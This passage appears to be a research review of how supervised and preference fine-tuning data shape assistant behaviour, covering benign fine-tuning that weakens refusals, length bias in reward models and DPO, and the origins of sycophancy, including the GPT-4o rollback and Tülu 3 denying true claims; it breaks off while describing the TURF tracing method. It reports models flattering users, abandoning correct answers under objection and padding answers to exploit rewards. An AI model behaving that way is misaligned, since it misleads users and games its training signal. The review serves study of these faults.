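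Companies often fine-tune a finished assistant on data for their own task. In 2023, Xiangyu Qi and colleagues reported that this can weaken the model's refusals even when the data contains nothing harmful. In *What is in Your Safe Data?*, He, Xia and Henderson (2024) looked for the ordinary examples responsible, mainly in Llama 2 chat models, and found that lists, bullet points and math questions were common among the most damaging. The paper suggests that safety training mostly affects the first few words of an answer. If so, training on answers that go straight into a list or a calculation could make the model less likely to begin with a refusal.

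Newer tests confirm that ordinary data can weaken refusals but give a different picture of which data does it. Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, compared 138 fine-tuned versions of eight chat models. They counted refusals as weakened if the share of harmful requests that a model complied with rose by at least 10 points. In the main comparison, with 21 fine-tuned models per dataset, general instruction data did most of the damage:

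| Training data | Models with weakened refusals (of 21) |
|---|---|
| Alpaca (general instructions) | 21 |
| Dolly (general instructions) | 18 |
| Code-Alpaca (coding instructions) | 15 |
| GSM8K (grade-school math) | 3 |
| MedQA (medical exam questions) | 0 |

All three GSM8K cases came from one model, OLMo 2 13B. In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, compliance with harmful requests was 0.7% before training on GSM8K and 0.3% after. This conflicts with He and colleagues' results on math and with *RefusalGuard* (2026), which reports a substantial loss of safety after training the same Llama model on GSM8K. Differences in training settings or safety tests could explain the conflict. Until someone varies these one at a time, the claim that math data weakens refusals is best limited to some models and training runs.

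How researchers detect refusals could also contribute. A simple method searches each answer for phrases such as "I cannot" and counts everything else as compliance. *Group-Balanced Supervised Fine-Tuning for Knowledge-Intensive Domains* (2026) warns that this undercounts refusals in fine-tuned models, which may refuse in a new style. In He and colleagues' main comparison, keyword matching gave a higher failure rate than a judge model for every training set, partly because the judge counted only the most harmful answers. Cao and colleagues used two judge models, which agreed on 98.1% of answers.

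Harmful compliance also varied between repeated runs. When Cao and colleagues fine-tuned the same model on the same dataset with three different seeds, the results usually differed by about 5 points, but in one case by 26. For 4 of 40 combinations of model and dataset, some runs crossed the 10-point threshold and others didn't. A single fine-tuning run is therefore weak evidence that a dataset is safe.

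Cao and colleagues also tested whether fine-tuning had removed the models' internal distinction between harmful and harmless requests. They trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, to separate the two kinds of request in each original model, then applied it unchanged to the fine-tuned versions. At the end of the user's request, the probe separated them about as well as before in every model, including those that complied with most harmful requests. Just before the answer began, the separation had shrunk to a median of 38% of its original size in models with weakened refusals, compared with 87% in the others.

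So after ordinary fine-tuning, a model still seems to recognize harmful requests but to respond to them differently. This counts against forgetting as the explanation and fits He and colleagues' suggestion about the first words of an answer. The evidence is correlational, however, because a probe can detect information that the model doesn't use. With requests from other datasets, the separation at the end of the request also fell somewhat, to a median of 84% in the models with weakened refusals.

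The same probes may help explain over-refusal. In the original models, the probe just before the answer flagged 97–99% of harmful requests from new sources, but also 47–83% of harmless requests written to look harmful. The probe at the end of the request flagged only 1–6% of those harmless requests, but it caught just 27–51% of the harmful ones. Activity just before the answer therefore seems to reflect the model's inclination to refuse more than how harmful the request is. If ordinary fine-tuning reduces that inclination, it may also reduce over-refusal, which a test containing only harmful requests would not measure.

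## Which data makes answers longer?

SFT and preference training can both lengthen a model's answers. In SFT, the model imitates the length of the answers in its training data. Preference training uses comparisons between answers, so if the longer one is usually preferred, the model can learn to write answers far longer than is typical in the data.

The first Tülu study shows indirectly how SFT data affects answer length, because its AlpacaEval win rates closely tracked the number of unique tokens in a model's answers. In three of the datasets Wang and colleagues used (ShareGPT, Open Assistant and GPT4-Alpaca), answers averaged more than 160 tokens, and the 13B models trained on these datasets won at least 58% of their comparisons. Answers in the other nine datasets averaged under 92 tokens, and no model trained on one of them won more than 22%.

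Alpaca and GPT4-Alpaca use the same 52,002 prompts, so comparing them is close to a controlled comparison. Davinci-003 wrote Alpaca's answers, which average 65 tokens, and GPT-4 wrote GPT4-Alpaca's, which average 162. The win rates were 21.9% for Alpaca and 63.1% for GPT4-Alpaca. GPT-4's answers are probably better as well as longer, so length may not explain the whole difference in win rate.

### How a slight lean becomes a strong habit

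Preference data can have a larger effect than its labels suggest. Suppose every prompt has one long answer and one short answer, and labelers choose the long one in 60% of pairs. Suppose also that the reward model can detect only which answer is longer. It fits the labels best when it scores the long answer higher by

$$b = \ln\frac{0.6}{0.4} \approx 0.41$$

because the Bradley–Terry model then gives the long answer a 60% chance of winning. By the same solution that DPO relies on, the optimal policy under a drift penalty of weight $\beta$ changes the odds of the long answer to

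$$\frac{\pi^*(\text{long})}{\pi^*(\text{short})} = e^{b/\beta}\,\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\text{long})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\text{short})}$$

With $\beta = 0.1$, the odds increase by a factor of $e^{4.05}$, or about 58. A model that initially wrote the long answer half the time would write it 98% of the time. With $\beta = 1$, the factor would be only 1.5, and the model would write the long answer 60% of the time, as often as the labelers chose it. Most of the increase therefore comes from the weak penalty, although the labels determine its direction.

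Now suppose the 60% is the average of two sources of equal size. Labelers choose the longer answer in 50% of pairs in the neutral source and 70% in the leaning source.

| Preference data | Long answer chosen | Bonus for length | Odds multiplied by | Long answers after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both sources | 60% | 0.41 | 58 | 98.3% |
| Without the leaning source | 50% | 0 | 1 | 50% |
| Without the neutral source | 70% | 0.85 | about 4,800 | 99.98% |

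Removing the source that favors longer answers eliminates the model's tendency to write them, while removing the neutral source strengthens that tendency, because the neutral pairs were diluting the preference for length. Training on the neutral source alone would not reveal this effect, since it doesn't change answer length. An experimenter who removed the neutral source could also overlook the effect by measuring only the share of long answers, which rises by less than two points because it was already near 100%.

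The example is much simpler than real training. Real answers vary continuously in length, and training usually stops well short of the optimum. Reward models also respond to content, so if long answers tend to be better, part of the 0.41 is a reward for quality. But adding other rewards doesn't necessarily weaken a length bonus. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues, 2026) applies the same formula to a reward with several independent parts and shows that each part multiplies an answer's probability by its own factor.

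### How much of the reward is length?

Real reward models can come close to the one in the example. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu et al., 2023) trained reward models on three preference datasets and used them for reinforcement learning on 7B LLaMA models, which are long outdated.

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| What determined the labels | human judgments | upvotes | instructions used to generate each answer |
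| Longer answer chosen | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Correlation of reward with length | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Average tokens before and after training | 100 → 230 | 203 → 257 | 59 → 94 |
| Reward gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Win rate over the SFT model, learned reward | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate over the SFT model, length-only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |

To separate length from other improvements, Singhal and colleagues grouped answers by length, in 20-token ranges, and measured how much the reward rose within each group. On WebGPT, the reward hardly rose within groups, so almost all of the gain came from longer answers. The within-group increase was higher on Stack, which may partly reflect a limit on answer length that left the model little room to write more.

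WebGPT had the weakest bias toward long answers but the strongest correlation between reward and length, so the size of the bias doesn't reliably predict its effect. Singhal and colleagues tracked how confident each reward model was about its training pairs and found that confidence stayed near zero for most pairs. The confident predictions, including the wrong ones, mostly favored the longer answer. Even a slight length bias can dominate what a reward model learns if the dataset contains few other patterns that are easy to learn.

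The length-only reward depended only on how close an answer came to a target length. It produced about the same win rates as the learned rewards. The judges were OpenAI models that may favor long answers, but this can't fully explain the result. When Singhal and colleagues instead had the SFT model generate eight answers and kept the longest, the win rates were only 48% on WebGPT and 52% on RLCD, although these answers were longer than those of the model trained for length. They suspect that the drift penalty discourages repetitive padding, so the model has to become more descriptive to write more. Removing the penalty lowered the win rates on those two datasets to 53% and 51%, which supports this.

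### Length in DPO

DPO has no separate reward model but can amplify length in the same way. In *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, Park et al. (2024) trained the small model Pythia 2.8B on HH-RLHF and on TL;DR, a set of Reddit post summaries. On average, the chosen answers were only about 4 tokens longer than the rejected ones in HH-RLHF and 3 tokens longer in TL;DR. After DPO, the model's answers were about twice as long as those in the data. Smaller values of $\beta$ produced longer answers, as the formula predicts.

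Park and colleagues compared answer length with DPO's ratio of probabilities, which acts as an implicit reward. They found little or no correlation for answers in the preference dataset, but length explained 30–46% of the variation in the reward for answers that the trained model generated. A developer who checks a model only on its training pairs could therefore miss that it had learned to favor longer answers.

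*Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence* (2024) compared training on a full preference dataset with training on only the pairs whose chosen answer was longer. The two runs followed similar trends, which suggests that those pairs largely determine what DPO learns from the whole dataset.

### Which preference datasets favor long answers?

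In most preference datasets, the chosen answers are longer than the rejected ones, though usually by a small margin. Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, examined 14 widely used datasets and found that chosen answers were generally longer. Park and colleagues measured the difference in HH-RLHF and TL;DR, and Geng and colleagues measured it in Tülu 3's preference data. *PIKA* (2025) gives exact figures for its own synthetic dataset, and *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (2025) gives them for Skywork-Preference, a collection for training reward models.

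| Dataset | Average chosen answer | Average rejected answer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 79.6 tokens | 75.7 tokens | +5% |
| TL;DR | 37.9 tokens | 35.2 tokens | +8% |
| Tülu 3 preference data | 443.9 tokens | 441.3 tokens | +1% |
| PiKa | 5,343 characters | 4,969 characters | +8% |
| Skywork-Preference | 2,057 tokens | 2,337 tokens | −12% |

*Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) reports much longer texts for HH-RLHF, averaging 956 characters for chosen and 940 for rejected, perhaps because it counts more of each conversation. The 16-character difference is still only about four tokens, which agrees with Park and colleagues' figure.

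Averages can hide a length bias in the labels, so the share of pairs in which the longer answer wins is often more useful. In a pool of 155,000 human preferences, *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026) found that the chosen answer was shorter in 40.3% of pairs, almost the same bias as in the worked example. The labels in *PIKA* also favor length, since the longest of five candidate answers won for 30.8% of prompts and random choice would pick it for only 20%. *PIKA* itself concludes from the 30.8% figure that length was not the main factor in its labels.

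Preference data can favor longer answers because of the labeler or because of the models that wrote the answers. Ettinger and colleagues found both causes in the preference data for Olmo 3 Instruct. GPT judges tended to choose longer answers. In pairs labeled by model size, the larger model's answer was the chosen one, and it tended to be longer. Before filtering, the chosen answer was at least 538 tokens longer than the rejected one in a fifth of the GPT-judged pairs, and at least 564 tokens longer in a fifth of the size-labeled pairs.

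Labeling by model size doesn't always favor long answers. In Geng and colleagues' pairs from weak models, the rejected answers were generally longer, perhaps because the smallest models sometimes repeated themselves until they reached the length limit. Curci and colleagues found a clear length difference in pairs from Qwen and Gemma models but little difference in pairs from OLMo 2 models.

### From training pairs to reward-model biases

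In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) found that reward models trained on Skywork data did not favor brevity, although that might be expected if chosen answers in Skywork-Preference are shorter on average. They tested four such reward models, along with three general-purpose models acting as judges, for biases toward five features: length, lists, jargon, vagueness and agreement with the user.

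For each feature, GPT-4o rewrote answers to 100 questions to strengthen that feature while keeping the rest of the answer as similar as possible. The models preferred the more verbose version 60.1% of the time and the version with a list 89.5% of the time. Across all five features, they disagreed with the majority vote of three people in 39.4% of cases.

Bharadwaj and colleagues then looked for the same features in 2,500 of the training pairs. When only one answer contained a list, labelers had chosen it 65.5% of the time; when only one contained jargon, they had chosen it 54.4% of the time. On the rewritten answers, the features had an average correlation of +0.36 with a reward model's choices but −0.12 with people's. These results are consistent with the idea that training turns small imbalances into strong preferences, but they don't prove it, because nobody retrained the reward models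 without the unbalanced pairs.

The evidence is strongest for jargon. People liked lists nearly as much as the reward models did, so the models' bias toward lists may reflect a real human preference. The bias toward verbosity is harder to trace to the data, because rejected answers in Skywork-Preference are longer on average than chosen ones. A few very long rejected answers could cause this even if the longer answer was usually preferred, and the two studies may have used different versions of the dataset.

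To correct the biases, Bharadwaj and colleagues created counterexamples by taking pairs in which neither answer showed a feature and having GPT-4o add it to the rejected answer. They then trained the reward models to prefer the original chosen answer, and included ordinary pairs from Chatbot Arena to limit side effects. The models' disagreement with people fell by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness and 17.1 for jargon, but only 3.4 for length, a small change for a test with 100 questions. For lists, disagreement rose from 12.6% to 17.3%, because the counterexamples discouraged a preference that had already matched people's. Scores on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, hardly changed. The researchers did not test whether an assistant trained with the corrected reward models would write differently.

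A reward model's length bias can also depend on the subject. *One Bias After Another* (2026) had reward models choose between correct and incorrect solutions to grade-school math problems. An older model based on DeBERTa was right 83.7% of the time when the correct solution was verbose but only 49.5% when it was concise. Four newer reward models did better when the correct solution was concise. Among these four, the difference was largest for an 8B model from Ai2, which was right 56.2% of the time with verbose correct solutions and 81.2% with concise ones. A remedy that always penalizes length would worsen this bias toward concise solutions.

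### Is the extra length worth having?

A longer answer can contain more useful information, so a preference for length isn't always a mistake. Hu and colleagues make this argument by dividing an answer's quality into two parts. One covers properties that don't depend on length, such as correctness and consistency. The other is the amount of information, which they estimate with a measure of entropy.

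In one experiment, GPT-4 wrote different versions of its answers and then compared them with the originals. Detailed answers won more often than the originals, and concise ones won less often. But answers that repeated the same text three times lost, as did answers full of irrelevant detail, so length alone did not determine which answers won. Asking GPT-4 to be detailed, relevant and logical raised its AlpacaEval win rate from 50% to 70% without any training.

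This shows that GPT-4 favors answers with extra information, but not that users do. Preferences also vary by judge. *Judging the Judges* (2026) tested five judge models on answers padded with filler. Three favored the padded version, while Claude slightly favored the original. The judges could generally recognize when an answer was cut short, so a judge can favor complete answers and still reward padding.

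A judge that shares the bias in the preference labels will score the resulting verbosity as an improvement. In the first Tülu study, for example, a 7B model trained on the full mixture had a higher AlpacaEval win rate with GPT-4 as the judge (48.6%) than a 65B model trained only on human-written data (43.4%), but human raters found the 65B model's answers acceptable more often. A developer who relied on GPT-4's ratings would have drawn the wrong conclusion about which model was more useful, and perhaps about which data to use.

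Length-controlled evaluation tries to remove length bias from the score. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) describes how the length-controlled version of AlpacaEval fits a regression to the judge's choices and removes the part that depends on length. The adjusted win rates agree better with rankings from Chatbot Arena. Hu and colleagues instead compare each answer with a reference answer of similar length. With this method, DPO still improved Tülu 2 models, but by less than on AlpacaEval. In Olmo 3 Instruct 7B, DPO raised the length-controlled score from 21.8 to 43.3, which also suggests that its gains don't come only from longer answers.

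Correcting for length with either method underrates a model whose answers are longer because they contain more useful information. Both methods also change only the score and don't make a verbose model's answers any shorter.

### Balancing the pairs or changing the loss

To change the model itself, a developer can alter the preference data or the training objective. Singhal and colleagues balanced their data by discarding pairs until longer and shorter chosen answers were equally common at each size of length difference. The results varied widely:

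| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation of reward with length, before → after | 0.72 → −0.13 | 0.55 → −0.09 | 0.67 → 0.62 |
| Reward model's accuracy, before → after | 61.5% → 52.6% | 70% → 61.9% | 80% → 73.1% |

On Stack, the model trained with the balanced reward wrote answers of 148 tokens, down from 257 before balancing, and won 57% of comparisons with the earlier version. On WebGPT, balancing left the reward model barely better than chance, which suggests it had learned little besides length. On RLCD, the reward model still favored long answers after the pairs were balanced. Balancing also left less training data, which may explain part of the drop in accuracy.

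Ettinger and colleagues used a simpler filter for Olmo 3 Instruct, limiting the length difference between chosen and rejected answers to 100 tokens in the chat and multi-turn preference data. The filter led to shorter answers and lower math scores after DPO, but a better model after reinforcement learning. They suggest that a concise model made better use of the 8,000-token limit on its answers during reinforcement learning.

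Filtering preference data for reasons other than length can unintentionally change how often the shorter answer is preferred. *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* used TracIn, a method that estimates each example's influence from gradients, to keep the top 10% of its human preferences. The share of pairs with a shorter chosen answer rose from 40.3% to 80.6%, reversing the original preference for longer answers. In a random 10% sample, the share was 39.9%.

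Changing the DPO loss avoids discarding pairs. Park and colleagues added a term inside the loss's sigmoid function:

$$\alpha\,\big(|y_c| - |y_r|\big)$$

Here $|y|$ is an answer's length in tokens and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the correction. When the chosen answer is longer, the term accounts for part of the preference, so the pair changes the model less than it would if the chosen answer were shorter. At the same answer length, this method raised win rates by nearly 20% on HH-RLHF and 15% on TL;DR compared with using a larger $\beta$ to keep answers short. How much the correction shortens answers depends on the model. *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance* reports that it shortened one model's answers from 400 tokens to 250 but another's only from 403 to 377.

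The ordinary DPO loss adds up the change in log-probability over all the tokens of an answer. If each token's log-probability rises by 0.01, a 400-token answer gains 4 and a 200-token answer gains only 2. Length-normalized DPO, which Ai2 used for Tülu 3, divides each sum by the answer's length, which makes the two gains equal. *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) also targets DPO's sensitivity to length and reports answers 10–40% shorter with better scores. Neither method corrects the preference labels, so a model can still learn to write longer answers if the labels favor them.

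Correcting for length can also leave other shortcuts in place. Curci and colleagues reduced the length problem with a length-normalized loss. But training on answers of almost equal length from a pair of OLMo 2 models still gave poor results, because formatting alone was enough to distinguish the chosen answers from the rejected ones.

Suppressing length may make another bias worse. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3.2 3B Instruct by reinforcement learning, with and without a penalty on each token. The penalty shortened answers, but the model also became overconfident and less accurate on open-ended trivia questions. Its multiple-choice accuracy stayed the same. Without the penalty, neither confidence nor trivia accuracy changed. This comparison, with four seeds for each version, is good evidence that the penalty caused the harm. Lamparth and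 colleagues argue that training shifted toward other features that the reward model favored. Short answers also leave less room for reasoning and caveats, which could explain some of the effect.

Testing the reward model on existing answers can miss such side effects, because they appear only in what the trained assistant writes. Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published remedies for reward biases and found that none had enough reported evidence to rule out these side effects. They recommend measuring confidence, agreement with the user and correctness in the trained model's answers, as well as length.

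### Long reasoning traces

Longer answers often help reasoning models, which use the extra length to work through a problem. Ettinger and colleagues report that scores on MATH and on AIME, a math competition for high-school students, rise with answer length. Similarly, Guha and colleagues found that training on the questions with the longest solutions improved performance in math and coding.

Olmo 3 Think learned to write long traces mainly during SFT and DPO. Those stages had already taught it to write up to 32,000 tokens, which Ettinger and colleagues suggest is why length increased only slowly during reinforcement learning. The SFT and preference data are therefore the first place to look for the source of long reasoning.

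Later training data can also reverse a model's tendency to give long answers. Olmo 3 Instruct started from the Think SFT model, but after SFT on its own mixture, it gave short answers with none of the Think model's reasoning style. Starting from Think barely changed the average length of its answers.

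## Which data makes a model flatter users or contradict them?

Labelers can unintentionally reward a model for agreeing with the user. Researchers call the resulting fault sycophancy, which Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, define as seeking human approval in unwanted ways. They tested whether a model would praise a text more because the user claimed to like it, drop a correct answer when the user asked "Are you sure?", shift its answer toward the user's guess, or repeat a user's mistake about who wrote a poem. All five assistants they tested, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, were sycophantic.

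Flattering users and contradicting them are different behaviors, and training can increase one while reducing the other. In *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) identify five ways researchers measure sycophancy and point out that none of these researchers check whether people perceive the answers as sycophantic.

### What HH-RLHF's annotators rewarded

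To find out whether human preferences encourage sycophancy, Sharma and colleagues analyzed 15,000 pairs from the part of HH-RLHF that deals with helpfulness. GPT-4 compared the two answers in each pair on 23 features, including truthfulness, empathy and agreement with the user's views. A logistic regression then predicted which answer the annotator had chosen:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{23} \alpha_i \phi_i\Big)$$

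Here $\phi_i$ is 1 if answer A shows more of feature $i$, −1 if B does, and 0 if they don't differ. The weight $\alpha_i$ measures how much the feature matters. The regression predicted 71.3% of choices in held-out pairs, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data.

With the other features held constant, no single feature changed an answer's chance of winning by more than about 6 percentage points. Agreement with the user's views was consistently among the strongest features, though not always the strongest. Even a 6-point effect can be large after training. If agreeing answers win 56% of the time and the drift penalty has a weight of 0.1, training would multiply the odds of an agreeing answer by about 11, according to the formula used earlier for length. But the annotators also rewarded truthfulness, which favors disagreeing when the user is wrong, so the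 regression alone can't show whether training on these pairs would make a model more sycophantic.

Sharma and colleagues tested how optimizing with the reward model used to train Claude 2, a 2023 Anthropic assistant, affects sycophancy. The reward model's training data included some of the HH-RLHF pairs along with other human and AI judgments, so the results can't isolate that dataset's effect. They first sampled up to 32 answers per prompt from an earlier Claude model and kept the one with the highest reward. Choosing from more answers reduced two forms of sycophancy, shifting toward the user's guess and repeating the user's mistakes. During Claude 2's reinforcement learning, however, biased feedback and repeated mistakes both increased. The model was already sycophantic when reinforcement learning began, so earlier training probably contributed too.

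In a further test on 266 common misconceptions, the reward model scored a persuasive answer that endorsed the misconception higher than a bare correction 95% of the time. This may partly be because the model scores detailed answers higher, since the bare corrections gave no detail. A correction with an explanation usually scored higher than the sycophantic answer, but for the hardest misconceptions the sycophantic answer still won 45% of the time.

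### When does optimization increase sycophancy?

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derive a condition that helps explain these mixed results. Suppose the starting model agrees with a user's false claim with probability $p$ and otherwise corrects it. At the optimum under a drift penalty of weight $\beta$, the probability of agreement changes by

$$\frac{p(1-p)\,(m_{\text{agree}} - m_{\text{correct}})}{p\,m_{\text{agree}} + (1-p)\,m_{\text{correct}}}$$

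where $m_{\text{agree}}$ and $m_{\text{correct}}$ are the averages of $e^{r/\beta}$ over the starting model's agreeing and correcting answers. Sycophancy rises only if $m_{\text{agree}}$ is larger. Because the exponential gives most weight to extreme rewards, a few agreeing answers with very high rewards can increase sycophancy even if correcting answers earn more on average.

When optimization is weak, only the average rewards of agreeing and correcting answers matter. Shapira and colleagues trace the difference between these averages to pairs in which one answer agrees and the other corrects. The difference depends on the average log-odds that the agreeing answer wins, which can favor one kind of answer even when the other wins most comparisons. For example, if labelers choose the agreeing answer 60% of the time in nine-tenths of these pairs but only 1% of the time in the rest, agreeing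 answers win 54% of all comparisons. Yet their average log-odds are −0.09, so training slightly favors correction.

Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models favor agreement. They wrote prompts that included a user's false belief and generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each. Public reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score for roughly 30–40% of prompts. Picking the highest-scoring of several answers increased sycophancy on those prompts and reduced it on the others, which supports the part of the theory that links rewards to behavior. The link from labelers to rewards has less support because the study did not retrain a reward model on altered preference data.

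Shapira and colleagues also suggest that the bias is stronger when people rate answers to their own prompts, since they may hold the mistaken belief themselves. They did not test this, but it applies directly to ratings chatbot users give during their own conversations.

### The GPT-4o rollback

In April 2025, OpenAI added such ratings to the training of GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The company finished releasing the updated model on April 25 and began withdrawing it three days later. The updated model had flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

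OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes several changes in a model update, including better use of memory, fresher data and a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes these changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also says user feedback can favor agreeable answers and probably amplified the shift toward sycophancy.

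Comparing the model before and after the update gives good evidence that the update as a whole made it more sycophantic, but doesn't show which change was responsible. OpenAI doesn't report training a version without the thumbs data, and it calls its explanation an "early assessment" in which each change "may have played a part".

OpenAI's explanation also describes an interaction between changes that looked beneficial separately but caused harm together. But OpenAI did not test for sycophancy before release, so the separate trials could not rule out that a single change made the model more sycophantic. The thumbs-up and thumbs-down data could have caused most of the problem alone. Small trials with real users did not reveal the problem either, since those users liked the model, and their approval may have reflected the same bias as the ratings. User ratings are therefore a plausible contributor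 with a known mechanism, but establishing that they were the cause would require retraining the model without them.

### Sycophancy from pairs that contain none

Outsiders can run this kind of experiment with open models. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) repeated DPO for Olmo 3 7B Instruct on different parts of its preference data. They then asked each model factual multiple-choice questions, objected to its correct answers in 11 different ways, and counted how often it switched to a wrong one.

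| Preference data | Correct answers abandoned |
|---|---|
| None (SFT model) | 12% |
| Full mixture | 32% |
| Size-labeled pairs only (Qwen3 32B over Qwen3 0.6B) | 35% |
| The same pairs with the labels swapped | 0.6% |

Training on only the GPT-judged pairs produced less than half the increase that the full mixture did. The last two rows use identical prompts and answers, so the labels caused the difference between them.

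Yet the data contains almost no conversations like those in the test. Only 4% of the examples have more than one turn. A search found just 11 in which the user corrects a fact, and the model doesn't wrongly give in in any of them. The chosen answers agreed with users no more often than the rejected ones (5.9% against 6.4%). When only one answer endorsed a user's false premise, that answer was chosen just 10.6% of the time. A labeler's preference for agreement, the cause in Shapira and colleagues' theory, therefore can't explain this case.

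Blank and colleagues argue that DPO transfers the tendency to give in to objections from the models that wrote the answers. Qwen3 32B, for example, gives in 22.5 times as often as Qwen3 0.6B. Across 15 pairs of answer-writing models from three families, the logarithm of the ratio between the two models' rates explained 76% of the variation in how often the trained model gave in. But the larger models were usually also more sycophantic, so training a model to imitate the more capable of the two might have the same effect regardless of their sycophancy. Testing pairs in which the weaker model gives in more often would separate the two explanations.

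Sycophancy doesn't seem to come from a few bad examples. Removing the 60,000 pairs that an attribution method ranked as most responsible did not reduce it, and training on about 75,000 randomly chosen size-labeled pairs reproduced the full mixture's effect.

The prompts don't explain the result either. DPO on Tülu 3's preference data slightly reduced how often that model gave in. When Blank and colleagues kept the prompts but replaced the answers with ones from the two Qwen3 models, the model gave in more than twice as often as it had after SFT.

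### Is preference data the main source?

Two other studies from 2026 find that much of the sycophancy appears before preference training. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) reports results from three sycophancy benchmarks, run on three open models after each training stage. The models' scores after SFT were already at least 92% of their scores after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons.

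On Yang and colleagues' test of giving in to objections, DPO raised Olmo 3's rate only from 60.5% to 63.8%, which seems to contradict Blank and colleagues. The tests differ, though, because in Yang and colleagues' version the user proposes a specific wrong answer, often with invented evidence. Blank and colleagues found that naming a wrong answer makes every model give in more often, so the SFT model may already have given in to most of the objections that could sway it.

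*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) separates two behaviors that other studies often combine: shifting an answer toward a claim that appears alongside the question, and giving in when a user objects without offering a reason or an alternative. Base models already did the first, but mostly kept their answers after such an objection. Every post-trained model in the comparison gave in more often than its base model. In the Tülu 3 family, the SFT model gave in most often, and DPO reduced the rate.

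In all three studies, then, Tülu 3's preference data did not make the model more likely to give in to objections. But DPO raised its score on Yang and colleagues' test of agreement with users' opinions from 84.8% to 92.0%. Whether the preference data made the model more sycophantic therefore depends on which behavior is measured.

Yang and colleagues also tried to identify the datasets responsible. They found a direction in each model's internal activity that distinguishes agreement with the user from disagreement, then measured how strongly each dataset activates it. The four highest-scoring datasets for every model were SFT datasets, and datasets built around personas tended to score high. This is weak evidence that these datasets cause the behavior. The highest-scoring examples often contain words such as "glad" and "pleased", so the measure may partly detect a cheerful tone. For preference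 data, the difference in score between the chosen and rejected answers matters more than the average score, and the chosen answers scored higher in all three models.

### How 250 corrections taught Tülu 3 to deny true claims

Tülu 3 can also contradict users who are right. *Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi et al., 2026) traces one case to CoCoNot, a dataset Ai2 included partly to teach the model to reject false premises. About 250 CoCoNot examples, or 0.03% of the SFT mixture, correct false claims about inventions. One prompt asks when James Watt invented the airplane, and the answer explains that he didn't. After training, Tülu 3 also wrongly denies that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod.

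The model had apparently learned to associate the form of the question with a denial. Murray and colleagues call this kind of failure chunky post-training. Developers assemble a mixture from separate chunks, each with its own purpose, and the model learns accidental patterns in a chunk along with the intended behavior.

They tested this explanation by retraining the model. In one experiment, they varied the number of false-invention examples in the training data and added different numbers of correctly answered questions about true inventions. Removing false-invention examples and adding true ones each made the model less likely to deny true claims. Every version still rejected more than 90% of false claims, so these changes didn't eliminate the behavior the examples were meant to teach.

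In the other experiment, Murray and colleagues again varied the number of false-invention examples, but they either kept or removed the rest of CoCoNot. The model denied true claims less often when the rest was removed. The other examples in CoCoNot therefore contribute to the fault, even though they aren't about who invented what.

Murray and colleagues take this as a sign that datasets interact, but the rate would also fall if CoCoNot and the invention examples had separate effects that added together. The experiment with true inventions is clearer evidence of an interaction, because the same false-invention examples do less harm when the mixture also contains true ones.

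A model can be both sycophantic and too quick to contradict users. Tülu 3, for example, can deny a true claim in a user's question and still drop a correct answer when the user objects. Training a model to contradict users more may therefore make it deny more true claims without making it keep its correct answers.

### SURF: searching for unexpected faults

A developer is unlikely to think of asking about Franklin's lightning rod. SURF (Surfacing Unintended Response Failures) automates the search. It starts with a written description of a fault, such as contradicting a user who is right, and a list of prompt attributes, such as "asks for a yes-or-no answer". Murray and colleagues extracted their attributes from Tülu 3's SFT prompts. The search then repeats four steps:

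1. It draws up to five attributes at random, and a language model writes a prompt that has all of them. Each round produces about 360 prompts.
2. The model under test answers the prompts.
3. A judge model scores each answer from 0 to 100 for how clearly it shows the fault.
4. SURF keeps the highest-scoring prompts found so far and gives each attribute a weight equal to the total score of the kept prompts that contain it. Attributes with higher weights are more likely to appear in the next round.

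A SURF search usually settles within 5 to 15 rounds, and Murray and colleagues run about 15 in parallel to find different kinds of failure. SURF needs only a model's answers, so it also works on closed models. For example, when asked "Is 5+8=13?", Claude Haiku 4.5 called the sum incorrect and then gave 13 as the correct answer. Small changes in wording could matter a great deal. Haiku wrongly answered no to "Is 2+5=7?" in all 20 trials but never to "Isn't 2+5=7?".

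In SURF's search for unjustified contradictions, 85% of the final prompts for Tülu 3 produced one, compared with 52% for Haiku 4.5 and 9% for Claude Opus 4.5. These figures don't measure how often the models do this in ordinary use, because SURF looks for prompts that cause it. The comparison may also be unfair to Tülu 3, since the attributes came from its own training data.

### TURF: tracing a fault to training data

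TURF (Tracing Unintended Responses via Features) looks for the training examples behind a known fault, so it requires access to the data. As preparation, a language model writes ten short descriptions of every training prompt and ten of every answer. TURF converts the descriptions to embeddings and sorts those of the prompts into 25,000 clusters of similar meaning. Given a prompt and a faulty answer, it then works as follows:

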